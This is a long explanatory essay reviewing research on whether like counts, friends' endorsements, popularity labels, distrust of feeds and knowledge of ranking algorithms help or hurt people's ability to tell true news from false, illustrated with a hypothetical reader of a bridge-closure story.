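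The more likes and shares a low-credibility article displayed, the more often players liked or shared it and the less often they fact-checked it (rank correlations of 0.97 and −0.97). The correlations were weaker for mainstream articles, at 0.66 and −0.62. A rank correlation measures how consistently a rate rises or falls, not by how much, so 0.97 doesn't mean that large numbers misled most players. Players were still more likely to fact-check a low-credibility article than to like or share it.

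These are actions rather than beliefs, although the game's instructions linked the two by defining a like or share as an endorsement and a fact-check as a sign of distrust. Avram and colleagues think that people take a high number as a sign that many independent sources have validated the article. This would be the same error as counting five copied posts about the bridge as five discoveries, and people can exploit it with fake accounts.

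Ali, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fake news on Facebook*, measured belief directly. They showed 239 people either real or fake news with either many or few likes, and people found the fake news more credible when it had many likes. If the four groups were equal, each had about 60 people. Comparing two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is more than twice the average effect in the preprint. The likes may well have had some influence, but an experiment this small would probably overestimate it.

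The largest test found no sign that likes and shares make a story seem truer. It was one of five experiments, with 20,477 participants in all, on how a headline's surroundings affect belief in it. In 2018 and 2019, psychologists showed invented, misleading headlines to 7,788 visitors to Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, and asked them to rate each headline's reliability from 1 to 7 before they played. Headlines with more than 1,000 likes and retweets averaged 2.68, and headlines with fewer than ten averaged 2.76. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and a bandwagon effect would have made the popular headlines score higher.

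Visitors to such a site may be unusually wary of popular posts. But a second experiment with 628 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, gave much the same result, with averages of 2.64 for high counts and 2.62 for low ones. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, who varied counts alongside their AI labels, found no detectable effect on accuracy ratings either.

Counts have a clearer effect on what people do. In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) had 628 Americans scroll through 120 posts on a mock social media feed, liking or sharing whichever they chose. Three-quarters of the posts were news, drawn from a pool that was half true and half false. Among people shown random counts, higher counts made both liking and sharing more likely. The increase in sharing was about the same for true and false news.

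A story's popularity is a better reason to share it than to believe it. Someone who doubts a widely shared story can still expect it to interest her friends, but if she shares it, she adds to the count that the next reader sees. Epstein and colleagues call this a "rich gets richer" effect. They also found that sharing became harder to predict from a post's qualities, such as how informative or surprising other people had found it. A large count can therefore partly reflect earlier counts and luck.

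### Counts against no counts

Another group in the Bad News experiment saw the headlines with the counts cropped out. They rated the false headlines 3.07 on average, higher than either group that saw the counts. If the woman is like these participants, the bridge story would seem slightly less reliable to her with 2,100 likes or with three than with no count shown.

The psychologists suggest that the counts made the headlines look more like social media, which people distrust. That fits the Reuters Institute's finding that far fewer people trust news on social media than trust news in general. It also fits the drop in ratings for true headlines, which was 0.27 with high counts and 0.24 with low ones. Ratings for false headlines fell by 0.39 and 0.31 respectively. These figures would mean that people got better at telling true headlines from false ones by about a tenth of a point, but each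 person's score for true news was based on a single headline, which is too little to tell whether counts help.

The website also couldn't assign people to groups at random, so visitors picked a number from 1 to 3, which decided what they saw. More than three times as many people were in the low-count group as in the high-count one. A person's choice of number probably has little to do with how gullible they are, but random assignment would have removed the doubt. The Prolific experiment did assign people at random. Its participants also rated false headlines higher without counts, at 2.78, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

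Another experiment found the reverse. Shin, Wang and Lu (2022), in *Twitter and Endorsed (Fake) News*, showed 267 American Twitter users a tweet alleging that Bill Gates had planned COVID-19 vaccination to implant microchips in people. Some saw it with 318,000 likes and 139,200 retweets, and others saw no counts. The counts raised the tweet's average credibility rating by about half a point on a scale from 3 to 15, or 0.15 standard deviations.

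The result only just reached statistical significance. The counts were not the only difference between the groups, because the instructions also asked people who saw them to imagine that the tweet "goes viral". The researchers left out people who wrongly answered a question about the number of likes, so the result describes people who had noticed it. Some readers of an ordinary feed never look at the count. Since everyone saw the same false story, the experiment can't show how counts affect people's ability to tell true stories from false ones.

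Showing counts helped people favor true news over false news when sharing. Epstein and colleagues gave a second group the same kind of feed without any numbers. Based on their regression results, people without counts shared true news about 1 percentage point more often than false news, while people with counts shared it about 2.5 points more often. These gaps are small, but participants shared only around 6% of the news they saw. The total amount of sharing did not differ detectably between the groups.

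The researchers had expected counts to make people less sensitive to whether news was true. The numbers were random, so they contained no information about which stories to share. Epstein and colleagues think the counts may have made people more engaged and attentive, and so more likely to act on what they already knew. But participants only said what they would share, and their friends did not see their choices.

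This differs from Fakey, where large numbers helped low-credibility articles more than mainstream ones. Epstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the game's fact-check button, which reminded players at every headline that it might be false. Fakey also always showed counts, so it could show that large numbers are worse than small ones but not that feeds would be better without numbers. Instagram found little effect when it explored hiding likes.

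These experiments give no good reason to think that simply showing a like count makes false news more believable. The Bad News result comes from far more people than the microchip result, but those people were unusual and sorted themselves into groups. Both results would fit an effect that is close to zero and could be positive or negative depending on the audience and the story.

### Being told what other people believe

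People can like a post without believing it, which might explain why likes have only a weak effect. To test this, the psychologists who ran the Bad News experiment showed 730 people on Prolific three misleading headlines and one factual one, laid out as Facebook posts. One group read before each headline that a large majority of earlier participants, always more than 72%, had judged it reliable. A second group read that a similar majority had judged it unreliable. Two more groups saw five comments under each headline, which implied belief for one group ("As a new mum this is horrifying to read") and doubt for the other. The last group saw only the headlines.

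All participants rated the headlines and estimated what percentage of the general population would find each one reliable. This estimate is their *perceived consensus*, or how many other people they think believe a claim.

| What participants saw | Average rating of false headlines (1 to 7) | Estimated share of the public who would believe them |
|---|---|---|
| Most earlier participants believed it | 2.83 | 61% |
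| Comments implying belief | 2.48 | 55% |
| The headline alone | 2.34 | 49% |
| Comments implying doubt | 2.30 | 45% |
| Most earlier participants disbelieved it | 2.23 | 32% |

The ratings of the two groups who read the earlier verdicts differed by 0.53 standard deviations, nearly three times the preprint's average for social cues. Most of this gap came from the group told that others believed the headlines. Being told that others disbelieved them hardly lowered the ratings, perhaps because participants were already sceptical.

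Comments had less effect. Across the whole sample, the difference in effect between believing and doubting comments could have been due to chance. It became clear only among people who could later say which way the comments had leaned. The woman would have to open the 640 replies to the bridge story and read several to know which way they leaned. She might find people asking how they will get to work without the bridge, which implies they believe the story. But many of them may have read only the headline, so their replies would add very little evidence.

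#### How perceived consensus could work

The psychologists propose that a cue changes a reader's belief in a headline only if it changes how widely she thinks the headline is believed. She sees that a few people believe it, concludes that the public does too, and then finds it more believable herself. The figures fit this account, since the earlier participants' verdicts had no remaining effect on the ratings once the researchers controlled for each person's estimate of public belief.

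The account also explains why likes had so little effect. In the Prolific experiment on counts, people estimated what percentage of Twitter users would find each tweet reliable, and their estimates were about the same whether they had seen high counts, low counts or no counts. They apparently did not take a like to mean that the user thought the tweet was true.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, from perceived consensus to belief. The researchers randomly assigned the verdicts and comments, but they could not randomly assign what people thought the public believed. Someone who finds a headline convincing for her own reasons may assume that most people agree with her, in which case her belief would cause her high estimate of public belief, rather than the reverse. The experiment shows that stated verdicts change belief, but not whether they do so by changing perceived consensus.

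The study offers only a hint about how well people tell true news from false, because it included only one factual headline. Comments implying doubt lowered that headline's rating by 0.85 points, compared with showing it alone, but barely changed the ratings of the false headlines. If this held for news in general, sceptical replies would lower the ratings of true stories more than those of false ones, and people who read them would become worse at telling the two apart. One headline isn't enough to establish this, since the comments under it may have been unusually persuasive.

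#### Labels that say a story is popular

A feed can also use a label to tell users that a story is popular. In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post about digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to imitate someone who has died. Different groups saw the post labelled "recommended by online friend", "algorithmically recommended" or "algorithmically recommended because most read", or with no label.

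Participants then estimated how many people discuss the subject or act on it, and how much others approve of doing so. These estimates measure *perceived social norms*, which are similar to perceived consensus but concern behaviour instead of belief. None of the labels changed the estimates, either for participants' own social circles or for social media users in general, although the sample was large enough to detect small effects. Participants who thought well of algorithms did not respond differently.

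The labels may have been easy to miss. Participants rated how far they agreed that the post had been recommended because it was most read. Those shown that label averaged only 4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for those shown no label. Geber and Stahel did not ask whether the post was credible, so their result bears on only the first step of the consensus explanation. If even "most read" doesn't change ideas about what other people do, the grey "Recommended for you" label above the bridge story is unlikely to make the woman think the whole city believes it.

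### A friend's endorsement

The woman's feed also shows that a former colleague reposted the story. She can assess this colleague's judgement, unlike that of 2,100 strangers. The repost could be strong evidence if the colleague now works in the council's planning office, but it is almost no evidence if she reposts whatever annoys her.

Shin and colleagues used the microchip tweet to test whether a friend's endorsement makes a story more credible. Before the experiment, each participant named a Twitter user they often interacted with and felt strongly connected to, usually a close friend or relative. Participants then saw the tweet retweeted by either that person or the singer Bruno Mars. They rated it about half a point more credible, on the scale from 3 to 15, when the retweet came from the person they had named. This effect was roughly the same size as that of the counts.

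Every participant saw the tweet with a retweeter, so the experiment shows that a close friend is more persuasive than a celebrity, but not that a friend's retweet makes a false story more believable than no retweet at all. Bruno Mars, the celebrity, could have made the microchip story seem less credible, because people may not expect him to have views on vaccines. Close contacts were more persuasive if participants thought they were influential on Twitter, and Bruno Mars was more persuasive to people who often interacted with his account. A former colleague may have less influence than the close contacts in the study.

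The effects of the friend and the counts added together, with no sign that either strengthened or weakened the other. A careful reader would give the second cue less weight if the friend had retweeted the story because it was already popular, but the experiment was too small to show reliably whether people make this adjustment.

Friends' endorsements also affect which stories people think belong in a feed. In the second part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked their 20 participants to design a news feed for an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Four of the 15 available posts carried tags such as "Your friend liked" or "Student Union liked". Participants tended to include those posts or move them higher in the feed, and one reasoned that if a friend had reposted something, the imaginary user might want to repost it too.

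They were judging what would interest the user, not what was true, and many of them also said accuracy should guide the feed. But a design rule that moves friends' choices up would also raise a post like the colleague's, and the woman might then count its position, the repost and the likes as three reasons to believe it.

Geber and Stahel's "online friend" label had no measurable influence, but the friend was fictional, and participants who saw the label averaged only 3.0 out of 7 when asked whether social contacts had recommended the post. Shin and colleagues used a real person's name, which may be why their participants responded.

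Even then, what people already believed mattered far more. In the microchip experiment, the belief that someone had planned the COVID-19 outbreak predicted credibility more than six times as strongly as either the counts or the friend did. If the woman already thinks the council neglects its bridges, that opinion will probably do more to make her believe the headline than the 2,100 likes and her colleague's repost combined.

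## Does distrust of the feed help people tell true from false?

The woman on the bus might also doubt the bridge story simply because it reached her through the feed, if she thinks the app promotes whatever makes people angry. Her doubt protects her if the story is false but misleads her if it is true. If she doubts everything on her screen equally, she will avoid some false beliefs and miss some true news. Which of these matters more depends partly on what her feed contains.

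### Who distrusts the feed

People who distrust algorithms usually distrust editors too. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen ran focus groups and surveys in the UK, the US, Germany and Spain, and found that most people did not understand exactly how software filtered their news. People still did not accept its choices uncritically, because they doubted all news selection, including selection by journalists. Fletcher and Nielsen called this attitude *generalised scepticism*. The Reuters Institute's *How do people feel about news selected by algorithms on social media?* (2018) summarises their work.

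Younger people viewed algorithmic selection more favourably than older people did. According to the abstract of *Generalised Scepticism*, people who preferred celebrity and entertainment news to harder subjects were also more likely to approve of software that selected news based on what their friends had read.

In the Reuters Institute's *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023), 27% of people surveyed thought that selection by editors and journalists was a good way to get news. For automatic selection, the figure was 30% when it was based on people's own past reading and 19% when it was based on their friends' reading.

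The correlation between any two of these views was about 0.5, so people's opinions of editors account for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in their opinions of algorithms. Still, the institute found few people who liked editors' choices but disliked software that chose stories based on what they had read.

Approval of all three methods had fallen in the seven years since 2016, by six points for software that selects stories based on past reading and by three for the other two. The share of people who disapproved hardly changed, while the share with no view either way grew by four to six points. Approval varied more between countries than over time. For algorithmic selection, it was lowest in the UK, Denmark and Hungary, and almost twice as high in Spain, South Korea and Brazil.

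People who trusted the news also tended to approve of algorithms. Among those who strongly agreed that they could trust most news, 52% approved of software choosing stories based on their past reading, and 55% approved of editors choosing them. This seems to conflict with the survey by Araujo and colleagues, in which Europeans who trusted the media more were more negative about AI recommending news. The wording may explain the difference, because the institute described software that learns from the reader's own habits, which sounds more like a convenience than a replacement for journalists.

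None of these figures measures belief in particular stories. Someone can think her feed is a poor way to get news because it is full of football, and still believe every story it shows her. The survey also found distrust unrelated to falsehood, with 48% worried that personalised news might make them miss important information and 46% that they might miss challenging viewpoints. That worry helps a person who has heard a rumour about the bridge, because she will not treat its absence from her feed as proof that it is wrong.

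### What distrustful people go by instead

People who trust no news outlet still have to decide whether a given report is true. The Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* is based on interviews with 100 people in Brazil, India, the UK and the US who had little trust in news and little interest in politics. During video calls in December 2021 and January 2022, participants opened Facebook, WhatsApp or Google and talked through what they saw.

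They rarely clicked on news stories and instead judged them in passing by six kinds of cue: what they had heard about the outlet, which friends had shared the story, the wording of the headline, the pictures, whether it was an advert, and platform features such as like counts, labels and the order of search results.

Many of these people distrusted journalists far more than platforms. Some believed that platforms employed experts who hand-picked the most reliable sources. Rosemary, a 31-year-old American, thought Google tried to put reputable sources first. People with little trust in news can therefore have a lot of trust in ranking, and someone like Rosemary might find the bridge story more credible because it appears near the top of the screen.

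Others read the same cue in opposite ways. WhatsApp labels some messages "forwarded many times" to help slow rumours. Vidya, in India, thought a message that had travelled so far must have something good in it. Aarti, also in India, took the label as a sign of promotion or propaganda. Patricia, a 70-year-old in the UK, said she trusted posts with Facebook's warnings "more than anything", because she thought the company was hiding the truth.

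Patricia's distrust does more damage than ignoring the warnings would. Suppose Facebook puts a warning on the bridge story, and its labeling is right 80% of the time for true and false stories alike. A reader who starts out 60% confident that the story is true should drop to 27%. If Patricia treats the warning as equally strong evidence that the story is true, she rises to 86%.

Distrustful people scrutinized headlines more actively than any other cue. Pedro, in Brazil, said, "The catchier the headline is, I'm more suspicious of it." Celeste, in the UK, thought a boring heading might be more trustworthy. Australians seem to share this suspicion. Participants in the diary study *Everyday encounters with misinformation online* spent a week flagging whatever they considered misinformation and, according to a summary of the study, mostly blamed clickbait and sensationalism from mainstream Australian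 outlets.

#### Asking other people

Young people often trust other people's reactions to information instead of its source. In *Practicing Information Sensibility*, Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues (2023) studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24 through paired interviews, a week-long diary and individual interviews. Several of the researchers worked at Google or its subsidiary Jigsaw. The paper uses the term *information sensibility* for a socially informed sense of what information is worth. Participants wanted to know whether a claim was true, but also what people like them thought of it and whether they would look foolish for repeating it.

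Participants often read the comments first. Adam reasoned that if many commenters had the same information, "it had to come from somewhere". He is right, but the source may be a single mistaken post that everyone else has read, as with the five posts about the bridge.

Two teenagers looked into a rumour that the singer Katy Perry had killed a nun. They found no clear answer from the major news outlets, so they checked TikTok. Her fans had not mentioned the story, and the teenagers decided it must be false because they would have heard about it from fans if it were true. Fans follow a singer closely, so their silence is better evidence than the silence of a general feed. That evidence would be weaker if fans tended to keep quiet about embarrassing stories.

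Other participants relied on someone they trusted to sort the news for them, such as the podcaster Joe Rogan, the psychologist Jordan Peterson or an uncle who sent links. The researchers call this *surrogate thinking*. It can work well if the trusted person is careful, but that person's mistakes then affect all of the reader's beliefs. A relative's mistakes are also hard to reject without causing a family argument.

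One participant, Isabel, said she would probably believe a video more if it had more likes. The experiments on like counts found effects close to zero, so people may be wrong about which cues sway them. Interviews are better evidence of what people notice and how they justify their judgements than of what changes their minds.

Some participants in the study by Hassoun and colleagues had followed the advice to question everything and consult many sources, and had ended up on fringe sites. The researchers deliberately recruited 16 people who used alternative media, such as the forum 4chan, so this was probably more common in their sample than among young Americans in general. General doubt could still plausibly backfire this way, because a reader who distrusts the city newspaper and an anonymous forum equally has no reason to believe the newspaper over the forum when they disagree.

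People who try to avoid the news still have to judge whether it is true. In a long-running study of Australian social media users, Gray (*How social media users get their news*, 2026) repeatedly saw self-described news avoiders learn about major events from memes, hot takes, call-outs and comment threads. CJR's *I'll Hear About It Eventually* (2025) describes the same habit in the US. The woman can learn from a joke about Mill Bridge that something has happened, but the joke has no outlet's name for her to weigh and often no claim definite enough to check.

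### Fewer false beliefs and worse judgement

A hypothetical group of readers believes 60% of the true stories in their feeds and 30% of the false ones. After watching a documentary about manipulative algorithms, they become warier of everything and believe 45% of the true stories and 20% of the false ones.

They believe a third fewer false stories, but their discernment has shrunk from 30 points to 25.

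Whether the readers are better off also depends on how many of the stories they see are false. The table shows both kinds of mistake, believing a false story and rejecting a true one, per 100 stories.

| Stories in the feed | Mistakes before the documentary | Mistakes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true, 10 false | 39 | 51.5 |
| 50 true, 50 false | 35 | 37.5 |
| 20 true, 80 false | 32 | 27 |

Extra doubt makes these readers more accurate only if more than 60% of the stories are false. In the ranked Twitter feeds that Duskin and colleagues recorded, 9% to 29% of links went to unreliable sites, and even those sites publish some true stories. Readers of feeds like these would make more mistakes after the documentary.

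The table treats believing a false story and dismissing a true one as equally bad, which they often aren't. If believing a false story did three times as much harm, extra doubt would do more good than harm once a third of the stories were false. That ratio might be right for stories about miracle cures, but it is harder to defend for local news, where someone who dismisses a true story about a bridge closing may arrive to find it closed.

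A person who believes nothing scores zero on discernment, even if she can tell which stories are more likely to be true. For this reason, researchers sometimes use a second measure, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true story above a randomly chosen false one. This chance stays the same if she becomes equally doubtful of every story, because that only raises her threshold for believing one. It rises only if she gets better at telling true stories from false ones.

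### What happens when experimenters induce doubt

In experiments, people believe a story less because of where they see it, though the drop is smaller than surveys about trust would suggest.

#### The same story on Facebook

In May 2018, for *A Platform Penalty for News?*, Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues showed Americans previews of two real but little-known news stories, one about the wrestler Kane running for mayor and the other about a man sentenced to 50 years in prison for stealing fajitas. About 600 people saw the previews as they would look on a news website, and about as many saw them as Facebook posts from the same newspapers. Everyone rated the stories for accuracy, credibility and trustworthiness on scales from 1 to 4.

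The average rating fell from 2.86 on the website to 2.80 on Facebook for the wrestler story, and from 2.13 to 2.05 for the fajita thief story. Across both stories, the Facebook setting lowered ratings by 0.09 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the website version would rate a story higher than a randomly chosen reader of the Facebook version about 52.5% of the time.

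In surveys from that period, 72% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, compared with 37% for information from social media. The experiment shows that the platform's name explains little of that gap. People who say they distrust news on social media are probably thinking of different stories, such as those from sites they have never heard of.

Both stories were true, so the penalty only reduced belief in accurate news. The researchers did not test false stories, which might have lost more or less belief.

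They did test whether a low-credibility post lowers the ratings of stories near it. Other participants saw the same two stories in a mock Facebook feed, below either a post about the weather or a low-credibility article. Compared with the weather post, the low-credibility article lowered the fajita story's rating by 0.085 points and raised the wrestler story's by 0.073. Either change alone could have been due to chance, but chance was unlikely to produce so large a difference between them. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so the finding needs to be replicated.

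They suggest that a plausible story looks more credible next to a bad one, while readers distrust a less plausible story along with the bad one. This can mislead readers, because implausible stories are sometimes true, as the one about the 50-year sentence was.

#### A warning about fake likes

Warning people about manipulation had a larger effect. In *The Impact of Social Endorsement Cues and Manipulability Concerns* (2021), Lee, Liang and colleagues randomly assigned 2,304 Americans to read either an article about how people manipulate likes and shares or an unrelated sports story. Everyone then saw a fictional organisation's news post about either support for a third political party or teenage marijuana use. Some posts showed thousands of likes and shares or a dozen comments, some showed only a few of either, and some showed none.

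The warning made people doubt the post, whereas the researchers had expected it to make them rely less on the likes. Those who had read about manipulation rated the post's credibility at 3.28 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.59 for the others. The gap is about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly three times the Facebook penalty, and it was about as large for posts that displayed no likes, shares or comments.

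The warning about fake likes gave readers no specific reason to doubt a post that showed no likes. It apparently made them think that people manipulate news on social media in general. Lee and colleagues caution that campaigns against misinformation could have the same effect. But participants rated the post shortly after reading the warning, and the effect may fade. The experiment also did not compare true posts with false ones, so it can't show whether the warning made readers worse at telling them apart.

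#### Loud headlines on accurate stories

Distrusting catchy headlines seems to narrow the gap between how people rate true and false posts. In a study published in November 2026, Vijaykumar showed each of 203 adults mock social media posts that were true or false and in a plain or clickbait style. Participants rated the clickbait posts as less truthful and less credible, and the drop was larger for true posts than for false ones.

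An example with invented ratings out of seven shows why that hurts discernment. If plain true posts average 4.5 and plain false ones 3.0, the gap is 1.5 points. If clickbait styling lowers the true posts by 0.9 and the false ones by 0.4, the gap shrinks to 1.0. Part of the pattern may arise because posts that already have low ratings have less room to fall.

Participants who knew less about how news works were more likely to find clickbait credible, and the drop in liking, commenting and sharing occurred mainly among those who knew more. More skilled readers are therefore more suspicious of sensational headlines, but this suspicion can still lead them to reject accurate stories.

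Whether distrusting loud headlines is a good rule depends on how often they accompany false stories. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* distinguishes headlines that misrepresent the story from those that only tease it, and the story under a teasing headline can be accurate. Readers can also judge by more than style. In the experiment in *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?*, people rated soberly written news as truer than the same kind of news in a populist style, but whether an item was true affected their ratings more.

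### When some discount is rational

A sceptic can reply that she is right to doubt the feed, because engagement ranking favours false stories. Some evidence supports her. According to the research review in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news spread faster and more widely than true news on Twitter, and was more novel.

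The reply is sound, but it justifies only a limited drop in confidence. If a feed shows false stories 1.5 times as readily as true ones, the woman should lower her confidence in the story from 60% to 50%.

One weakness of the discount as a guide to the woman's feed is that nobody knows its size, because the evidence from Twitter and X varies with the accounts a person follows and with the year.

A reader may already have lowered her confidence in news from her feed. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues cite a research review in which people doubted true news more than they believed false news. If a reader's starting confidence already reflects years of warnings about social media, she would count the same evidence twice by marking every story down again.

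Even if a reader discounts the stories in her feed by the right amount, she still ranks them in the same order, from most to least likely to be true. The discount can usefully keep her from being too sure, but it can't help her decide which of two stories to doubt.

### Making doubt selective

Doubt helps readers tell true stories from false ones only if they doubt the false ones more, so they have to base it on something that differs between the two. Whether a story is infuriating might be such a feature. In the invented feed where 40% of false political stories and 20% of true ones are infuriating, true stories are half as likely as false ones to be infuriating. If the bridge story is infuriating, the woman's confidence in it should therefore fall from 60% to 43%. True stories are also 1.33 times as likely to be calm (80% versus 60%), so if the bridge story is calm, her confidence should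 rise to 67%.

A reader who uses anger in this way believes some stories more than before, which a blanket sceptic never does. If the feed is biased only towards anger, she has no further reason to discount a story for appearing there, because she has already taken the anger into account. The rule depends on accurate figures, though. If infuriating stories were no more likely to be false than others, it would change her confidence for no reason.

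Guo and colleagues tested a more systematic version of this idea. They used a language model to identify persuasion tactics, such as borrowed authority, appeals to fear and hints of a conspiracy, in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. One group received a full briefing on which tactics are common in misinformation and which tend to appear together, with a reminder that using a tactic does not by itself make a claim false. Everyone rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

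Belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09. Belief in the false claims was 0.23 points lower with the full briefing than with none. People became more sceptical of the false claims only, whereas blanket doubt would have lowered belief in the true claims too.

The gain was small, however. Discernment rose by 0.23 points on average, which could be due to chance. By the other measure, the probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely statistically significant. The briefing helped most on topics people said they had not known about, where discernment rose by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. The bridge story would be unfamiliar to almost anyone outside the city.

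The experiment has several limitations. After the briefing, participants reported how familiar they were with the topics, and the briefing might have affected their answers. An AI model wrote all the false claims, and false claims written by people may use different tactics. Among people given the versions that taught the tactics, 85% finished, compared with 92% for the other versions, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

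How much the reminder matters is also unclear. The researchers gave the same briefings to two language models that answered as simulated Americans. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was briefed on the tactics without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false ones did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. But the other model, GPT-4o-mini, did not become more doubtful of true claims without the reminder, and neither did the human participants.

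An equivalent reminder for feeds would be that ranking by engagement promotes true stories as well as false ones. None of these studies tested this reminder, but a warning like the one about fake likes, which only described manipulation, might have done less harm if it had included something similar.

#### Checking the story

Searching for the story is the most selective response to doubt, because a true story and a false one should produce very different results. Suppose the council's website lists 90% of planned demolitions, and has a 2% chance of showing a listing when none is planned, perhaps because of an old page. If the woman finds a listing, her confidence should rise from 60% to about 99%. If she finds none, it should fall to 13%. A general discount on the feed would have left her at 50% either way.

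Some of the distrustful people in *Snap judgements* did search online. Casimiro, in Brazil, saw a post about a Pfizer pill for COVID-19, looked it up on Google, found several sources that agreed and concluded the report was reliable. Pfizer did make such a pill. His method would have been weaker if the sources had copied one another, which is more likely in the first hour after a story breaks.

People who distrust the feed often don't check whether a post is true. Ricardo, a 20-year-old Brazilian, said he was not concerned about whether one Facebook post was reliable, because the topic did not matter much to him. Hassoun and colleagues also found that young Americans looked for information that was good enough for a conversation or an argument and were often content not to know for sure. That is sensible for celebrity gossip, but the woman has a reason to spend an extra minute checking news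 about a bridge she crosses every day.

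## Does knowing how ranking works make people better judges?

Most people won't look up every story in their feeds, so it would be useful if understanding the feed made them better judges of the stories they don't check. *Algorithmic knowledge* is a person's understanding of how feeds filter, rank and personalise content. Some researchers test this knowledge and others ask people to rate their own, and the two methods can give different results.

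In theory, knowing how ranking works should stop people from treating a story's appearance in their feed as evidence that it is true, but it should not make them better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose that, based on everything else she knows, the woman on the bus should give a typical true story a 60% chance of being true and a typical false one a 30% chance. If she also treats a story's appearance in her feed as mild evidence that it is true, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, those beliefs rise to 69% and 39%. Once she learns that the software predicts reactions and does not check facts, she should go back to 60% and 30%. She is no longer overconfident, but the gap between the two beliefs is still 30 points.

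Knowing how ranking works could help people tell true stories from false ones if it corrected mistakes that affect one kind more than the other. Someone who knows that lingering on a post brings more like it should stop treating repetition as confirmation, which would reduce belief in false stories more if they tend to be repeated more than true ones. Someone who knows that feeds leave out most posts also has a reason not to reject a true rumour just because it never appeared in their own feed.

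People can know a rule and still not apply it. Many of Enke's participants knew how the computer chose which numbers to show them and still ignored the hidden ones, though a reminder helped. A lesson about how feeds work may likewise have little effect weeks later unless something reminds people of it while they are scrolling.

### Quizzes and self-ratings

Myojung Chung, a journalism researcher at Northeastern University, has studied algorithmic knowledge in a series of surveys whose results changed over time. Chung and Wihbey wrote a quiz of nine yes/no questions about Facebook and X for the earliest survey, *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (2024). The table paraphrases four of the questions and applies the answers to the bridge story.

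| What the question asks | Right answer | What follows for the bridge story |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Facebook's feed always shows everything from accounts you follow | No | If it had not appeared, that would not prove it false |
| Whether strangers' views and shares affect the news you see on Facebook | Yes | It may be there because other people reacted to it |
| Whether X shows posts from people your friends follow but you don't | Yes | She may never have chosen to hear from the outlet |
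| Whether the X timeline simply runs in order of time | No | A post at the top may not be the latest news |

None of the nine questions is about whether ranking takes accuracy into account, so a person could answer them all correctly and still think that Facebook puts the most accurate stories first.

The quiz also measures knowledge only roughly. People who guessed every answer would average 4.5, and the averages were 6.12 in the United States, 6.05 in the United Kingdom, 5.70 in Mexico and 5.16 in South Korea. Mexican scores had a standard deviation of 1.49, and luck alone would have produced about 1.45 if every respondent had had the same 63% chance of getting each question right. The quiz therefore hardly separated Mexicans who knew more from those who guessed well. It did somewhat better in the United States, where the standard deviation was 1.73 and luck would account for about 1.40.

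Chung's next survey, reported in *When knowing more means doing less* (2025), used a self-rating scale instead. People rated how aware they were of 16 statements about algorithms on social media, from "not aware at all" to "completely aware". One statement was that what they see depends on their behaviour on the platform. The scale presents every statement as a fact, so nobody can get one wrong, and someone who had never thought about an idea could learn it from the question.

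Some of the statements are also criticisms, such as that platforms prioritize content that benefits them financially. Someone who resents social media companies may claim to be completely aware of this without knowing much about ranking. Any link between scores on this scale and distrust of social media may therefore come partly from the statements themselves.

In *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) reviewed research on how people understand algorithms and concluded that this research lacks a cohesive framework. Two studies of "algorithmic knowledge" can measure quite different things.

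### Knowledge and action against false content

Chung and Wihbey ran their surveys between April and September 2021, with 1,415 people in the United States, 1,435 in the United Kingdom, 1,798 in South Korea and 784 in Mexico. People took the quiz and said how likely they were to respond to misinformation in four ways: leave a comment warning others, share something that refutes it, share news of the harm it does, or report the post to the platform. In all four countries, people with higher quiz scores said they were more likely to act.

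The size of the link is unclear. Published estimates range from 0.07 in South Korea to 2.93 in the United States, with willingness measured on a scale from 1 to 5. The US figure can't be the gain from one more right answer, because that would take the average American, at 2.82, past the top of the scale. Willingness also didn't consistently rise with quiz scores across countries. Mexicans were the most willing to act, at 3.58, but came third on the quiz.

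Other differences between people could also produce the link. In the United States and the United Kingdom, liberals scored higher on the quiz than conservatives, and they may be more willing to challenge misinformation for political reasons. Chung (2023) used the same data in *What's in the black box?* to examine how knowledge might lead to action. Knowledge was associated with how much influence people thought misinformation had on themselves and on others. People who thought it influenced them were more willing to correct it, while those who thought it influenced others were more in favour of regulation and moderation.

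The headline of Chung's 2024 article for Nieman Lab gave the practical conclusion: "Want to fight misinformation? Teach people how algorithms work". Her next survey gave less reason to think teaching would be enough.

#### The cynicism explanation

In May 2025, Chung surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific. Those who rated themselves more aware of algorithms thought social media content was less reliable (r = −0.40), with awareness accounting for about 16% of the variation in these opinions. They were also less willing to correct misinformation (r = −0.23). *Trapped by what they know* (2025), a short notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described the result as complicating her earlier work.

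Chung's explanation is *algorithmic cynicism*, the feeling that acting against false content is pointless because algorithms control what people see. She modelled the idea on privacy cynicism, the resignation of people who worry about their personal data but do little to protect it because they think they have no control. This is a reasonable guess, but Chung points out that the survey did not measure cynicism. She also describes the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it.

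Social media use explains part of the pattern. Heavy users rated themselves less aware and were more willing to correct misinformation, perhaps because they comment more on everything. The correlation was −0.23, and people one point higher on the five-point awareness scale were on average about 0.36 points lower on the five-point willingness scale. In the appendix to *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung adjusts for social media use, education, politics and other characteristics, and the difference shrinks to 0.17 points.

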